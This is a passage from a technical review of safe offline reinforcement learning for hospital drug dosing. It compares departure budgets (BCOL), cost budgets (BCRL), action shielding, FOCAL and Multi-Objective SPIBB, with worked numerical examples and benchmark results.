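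A randomised trial can estimate the gain from the first departure that Select proposes. In a randomly chosen half of the stays, the doctors overrule that departure, the budget stays unchanged, and the policy then runs as usual. The difference in average return between the two halves is the estimated gain. If returns have a standard deviation of 4 points, about 250 stays in each half give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1 point at the usual 5% level. Randomising also removes the bias from clinical signs that the doctors acted on but did not record.

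### Signs of trouble

Returns will usually fall somewhat short of the prediction because Select favours departures whose value Q overestimates. If the trial finds no gain, the departures only add risk.

Using up the budget in the first few decisions is another warning sign. If no departure is actually better but errors in Q make half of them look better, a policy with B = 3 uses its whole budget in six decisions on average. An accurate policy may also depart early if the first doses matter most, so the hospital should compare the timing with a replay of the logged stays. If the policy departs much earlier on the ward than in the replay, the patients or the doctors' habits have probably changed.

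Departures may also cluster in states that the log rarely contains. If 5% of all decisions but 40% of departures occur in states with fewer than 50 records, the policy is probably choosing actions whose values Q overestimates. The hospital can respond to any of these signs by starting new patients with a smaller budget, which needs no retraining.

### When the budget runs out partway

Some treatments need several departures from logged behaviour in a row. A planner with exact values never starts a treatment it has no chance of finishing, but it may start one it will probably finish.

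Suppose switching a patient to another drug takes two departures from logged behaviour for 80% of patients and three for the rest. A completed switch gains 10 points and an unfinished one loses 10. With two departures left, the expected gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, so the policy starts the switch and leaves it unfinished for one patient in five. This is optimal within the budget, but a hospital could hardly justify stopping a treatment because the policy had used up its departures.

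One remedy is to give the policy a reserve of extra departures that it may use only to finish or reverse a change it has already begun. A reserve of one departure solves the problem in this example, but it weakens the guarantee. With c = 10, the bound c^B on rare events rises from a factor of 100 to 1,000.

Alternatively, the hospital can count the whole switch as one departure. The budget then limits the number of switches, and the number of changed decisions can be several times larger. Handing the patient to a doctor also works if the doctor knows which switch the policy was making. The clone μ̂ can't take over unless the recorded state shows that a switch is under way.

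### Renewing the budget in a task without end

Liu and colleagues define the budget over an infinite horizon, so in a task that never ends, B limits how many departures the policy can ever make. An insulin pump that sets a dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. With B = 10, the policy could make all ten departures on the first morning and imitate the logged behaviour from then on. Discounting encourages this, because at γ = 0.99 a gain a day and a half away counts for about 1% of an immediate one.

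The obvious remedy is to renew the budget every day. The policy's state must then include the time until the next renewal as well as b, because there are more opportunities to use a departure in 20 hours than in 20 minutes. The proof that BCOL's updates converge still applies with this addition.

However, the guarantee now covers only one day at a time. A daily budget of 10 allows 3,650 departures a year, and it allows 20 in quick succession just before and after the budget renews. The bound on rare events also weakens quickly over several days. If each departure can double an action's probability and B = 3, an event can become up to 8 times as likely in a day and up to 8⁷ (about 2 million) times as likely in a week.

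A rolling budget prevents the policy from using one full allowance just before renewal and another just after. Each departure counts against the budget for 24 hours, so no 24-hour period contains more than B departures. The state must include the time of each recent departure, which makes it larger.

Daily renewal also makes unused departures expire, so shortly before each renewal the policy will depart for any positive estimated gain. The same happens near the end of a hospital stay. Requiring a minimum predicted gain for every departure prevents this. The hospital should also keep measuring departures from the original μ, not from yesterday's policy, so that drift doesn't accumulate.

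### Unfamiliar states after a departure

Each departure can take the patient further from anything in the log. Suppose the log contains 1,000 decisions in some state, and doctors give a high dose 10% of the time, regardless of earlier doses. The log then shows what doctors did after one high dose in about 100 cases, after two in a row in about 10, and after three in about one. If a policy gives three high doses in a row, μ̂ is based on about one example of what doctors did next.

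The budget does not include the mistakes μ̂ makes as a result of a departure. Suppose μ̂ chooses a dose the doctors would not have chosen at 1% of decisions in familiar states and 20% in unfamiliar ones. If a departure at the fifth of 20 decisions leads to unfamiliar states for the rest of the stay, the expected number of mistakes over the remaining 15 decisions rises from 0.15 to 3.

A system also needs a rule for states that the log does not contain. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) estimates the behaviour policy μ from the frequencies in the log and gives every action equal probability in such states. This is workable in a simulation, but in a hospital it would mean a random dose. A neural clone has the opposite problem, since it returns a dose in these states just as it does in states the log contains.

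It is safer for a doctor to take over whenever the patient is too far from any logged state. Requiring enough records before the policy departs from logged behaviour, as Decision Points RL does, would also prevent many of these cases, provided the requirement covers what the doctors did next.

### Harm that the logged behaviour already causes

If the doctors exceed the hospital's cap on the total amount of the drug in 8% of stays, a policy with B = 0 that copies them perfectly will also exceed it in 8% of stays, because a departure limit only controls how much worse than μ the policy can be. Galesloot and colleagues make the same objection to SPIBB, which assumes that μ is safe.

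To limit harm directly, the designer gives each step a cost as well as a reward and requires the expected total cost to stay below a limit. A common approach multiplies the cost by a weight, subtracts the result from the reward and adjusts the weight until the policy meets the limit. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training often oscillates or produces policies that earn almost no reward. Adjusting the weight also usually requires estimating the new policy's cost from the log, which is subject to the errors of off-policy evaluation.

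Chemingui and colleagues avoid these estimates by choosing among a few fixed weights for the safety penalty during training. On DSRL, a standard benchmark for safe offline learning, two weights were enough to match or beat earlier methods, and using more than five added little.

### A budget for accumulated cost

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) instead adds a remaining budget to the state, much as BCOL does. This budget, δ, limits accumulated cost, so a harmful dose uses up some of it even if the doctors would have given the same dose.

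BCRL first learns Q_C(s, a), the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve after taking action a in state s, without using the reward. V_C(s) is the lowest value of Q_C in state s. The policy then maximises reward using only actions with Q_C(s, a) ≤ δ.

Subtracting each cost from the budget as it occurs can break the limit on expected cost when outcomes are random. Suppose a patient has a budget of 6 and receives a dose with no immediate cost. The dose leads with equal probability to a good state, where the lowest expected future cost is 0, or a bad state, where it is 10. The expected future cost of the dose, Q_C, is therefore 5, which is within the budget, so the dose is allowed. Because nothing has been subtracted, the budget is still 6 in both states. The policy can then incur a cost of 6 in the good state and must incur at least 10 in the bad one, for an average of at least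 8, which exceeds the limit of 6.

Brahmanage and Kumar use this update instead:

δ′ = V_C(s′) + (δ − Q_C(s, a))/γ.

The next table applies it to the example without discounting.

| State after the dose | Lowest future cost | Budget with exact tracking | Budget with BCRL's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Bad | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| Average cost if the policy uses all it can | – | 8 | 6 |

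BCRL's update keeps the average cost at 6. It provably keeps the expected cost within the limit, provided some policy can meet that limit. But half of the patients in the example may still incur a cost of 11, so the guarantee does not hold for every episode, whereas BCOL's cap on departures does. The proof also assumes the exact Q_C is known, but in practice a network has to estimate it from the log.

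BCRL was tested on 38 DSRL tasks, where a normalised cost above 1 breaks the limit. Its average cost was 0.57, 0.67 and 0.81 in the three groups of tasks. Of the four competing methods, only CAPS also stayed below 1 in every group. BCRL's rewards nearly matched those of CAPS in two groups and were much higher in the driving tasks, at 0.69 against 0.38.

These averages hide some violations. In one task, BCRL's cost averaged 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10, which is possible only if some results were far above the limit.

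BCRL also learned to steer ships using historical traffic data from the Singapore Strait. It succeeded in 88% of tests, and its rate of close encounters with other ships was 0.26, compared with 0.30 for the recorded ships. CAPS had a lower rate, 0.23, but succeeded in only 73% of tests.

### Blocking dangerous actions

A limit on average cost, like a guarantee on average return, does not rule out rare disasters. Two other methods assess the danger of individual actions.

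FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues that varies its training objective with the estimated danger, also filters actions at run time. It generates several candidates close to the logged behaviour and discards any estimated to lead to a violation even if the safest possible behaviour follows. It then takes the remaining candidate with the highest estimated reward or, if none remain, the one with the lowest estimated danger.

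FISOR, an earlier method, was the only competitor that also met the cost limit on all 26 DSRL tasks. FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR in two of the three task groups and about the same in the third. It was also faster, taking 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps of a walking task, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR.

The benchmark checks the average cost per episode, so even these results do not show that every state was safe. Keswani and colleagues say that filtering reduces violations but does not eliminate them.

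Galesloot and colleagues obtain a formal guarantee by combining SPIBB with a shield, a rule that blocks actions in advance. They assume that the designer knows which states are unsafe, which states count as the goal, and which transitions are possible. The method then has four steps:

1. Use the log to calculate a range for the probability of each transition.
2. For every action, find the lowest probability within those ranges of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state, assuming the safest actions afterwards.
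3. Block the action if the corresponding probability of failure is above a threshold θ.
4. Apply the same rule to μ, sharing the probability of its blocked actions equally among the others, and run SPIBB from this shielded μ.

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every action that passes the shield also meets the threshold in the real task. As with SPIBB, small logs give weak bounds. In a task with 50 states, 4 actions and 4 possible next states for each action, the formula at δ = 0.1 gives a margin of 7 percentage points around a probability estimated from 1,000 records, and 70 points with 10 records. If no action in a state passes, the shield allows the one closest to the threshold and any others with a similar risk, so the guarantee does not apply in that state.

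The threshold also doesn't account for risks the patient has already faced. Suppose θ = 20%, and at each of 20 decisions one dose has a 10% chance of causing an unsafe state, while another is completely safe. The risky dose passes every time because the remaining risk is only 10% if the policy chooses the safe dose from then on. If the policy keeps choosing the risky dose, 88% of patients end up in an unsafe state.

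In experiments, shielding helped most when data were scarce. Galesloot and colleagues trained 1,000 policies for each setting in four simulated tasks. In the largest, a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded policies did better than the average unshielded policy at every log size. On a slippery grid with holes, shielded policies trained on small logs almost never fell in but also did not reach the goal. With large logs, shielded and unshielded policies usually performed about equally well.

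### Limiting departures and cost together

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) is the closest existing combination. It keeps Soft-SPIBB's error budget and treats each type of harm as a separate objective. In every state, the new policy's estimated value must be at least as high as μ's on every objective, so a large gain in reward can't compensate for extra kidney damage.

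Soft-SPIBB's high-probability bound then limits the loss on every objective, but it is still informative only for very small ε. It also limits harm only relative to μ's level, which may already be too high. Satija and colleagues explain how to add an absolute limit. With that limit, the algorithm returns no policy if the data cannot support one.

Combining BCOL's count with a cost limit would need a state that contains both budgets. BCRL's Q_C would also have to change, because it assumes that the policy can always switch to the safest behaviour. That switch may take more departures than remain. A suitable update would be

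Q_C(s, b, a) ← cost + γ E[min{min over a′ of Q_C(s′, b − 1, a′), average of Q_C(s′, b, ·) over μ}],

with only the average over μ when b = 0. This is BCOL's operator with cost in place of reward and a minimum in place of the maximum.

The limit on departures can conflict with the limit on expected cost. Suppose the doctors' decisions have an expected cost of 7, the cost limit is 6, and each departure lowers the cost by at most 0.4. A policy then needs at least three departures to meet the cost limit.

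The hospital could avoid this conflict by shielding μ first and counting departures from the shielded version, but then safety corrections no longer count towards the budget. Suppose doctors give low, medium and high doses with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the shield blocks the high dose. The low and medium doses rise to 65% and 35%, so a medium dose becomes 7/6 times as likely. Over 20 such decisions, a sequence of medium doses becomes about 22 times as likely as under the original μ, and none of that increase counts towards the budget.

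Liu and colleagues tested BCOL without a cost limit, and none of these cost-limiting methods counts departures. The combination appears to be untested.
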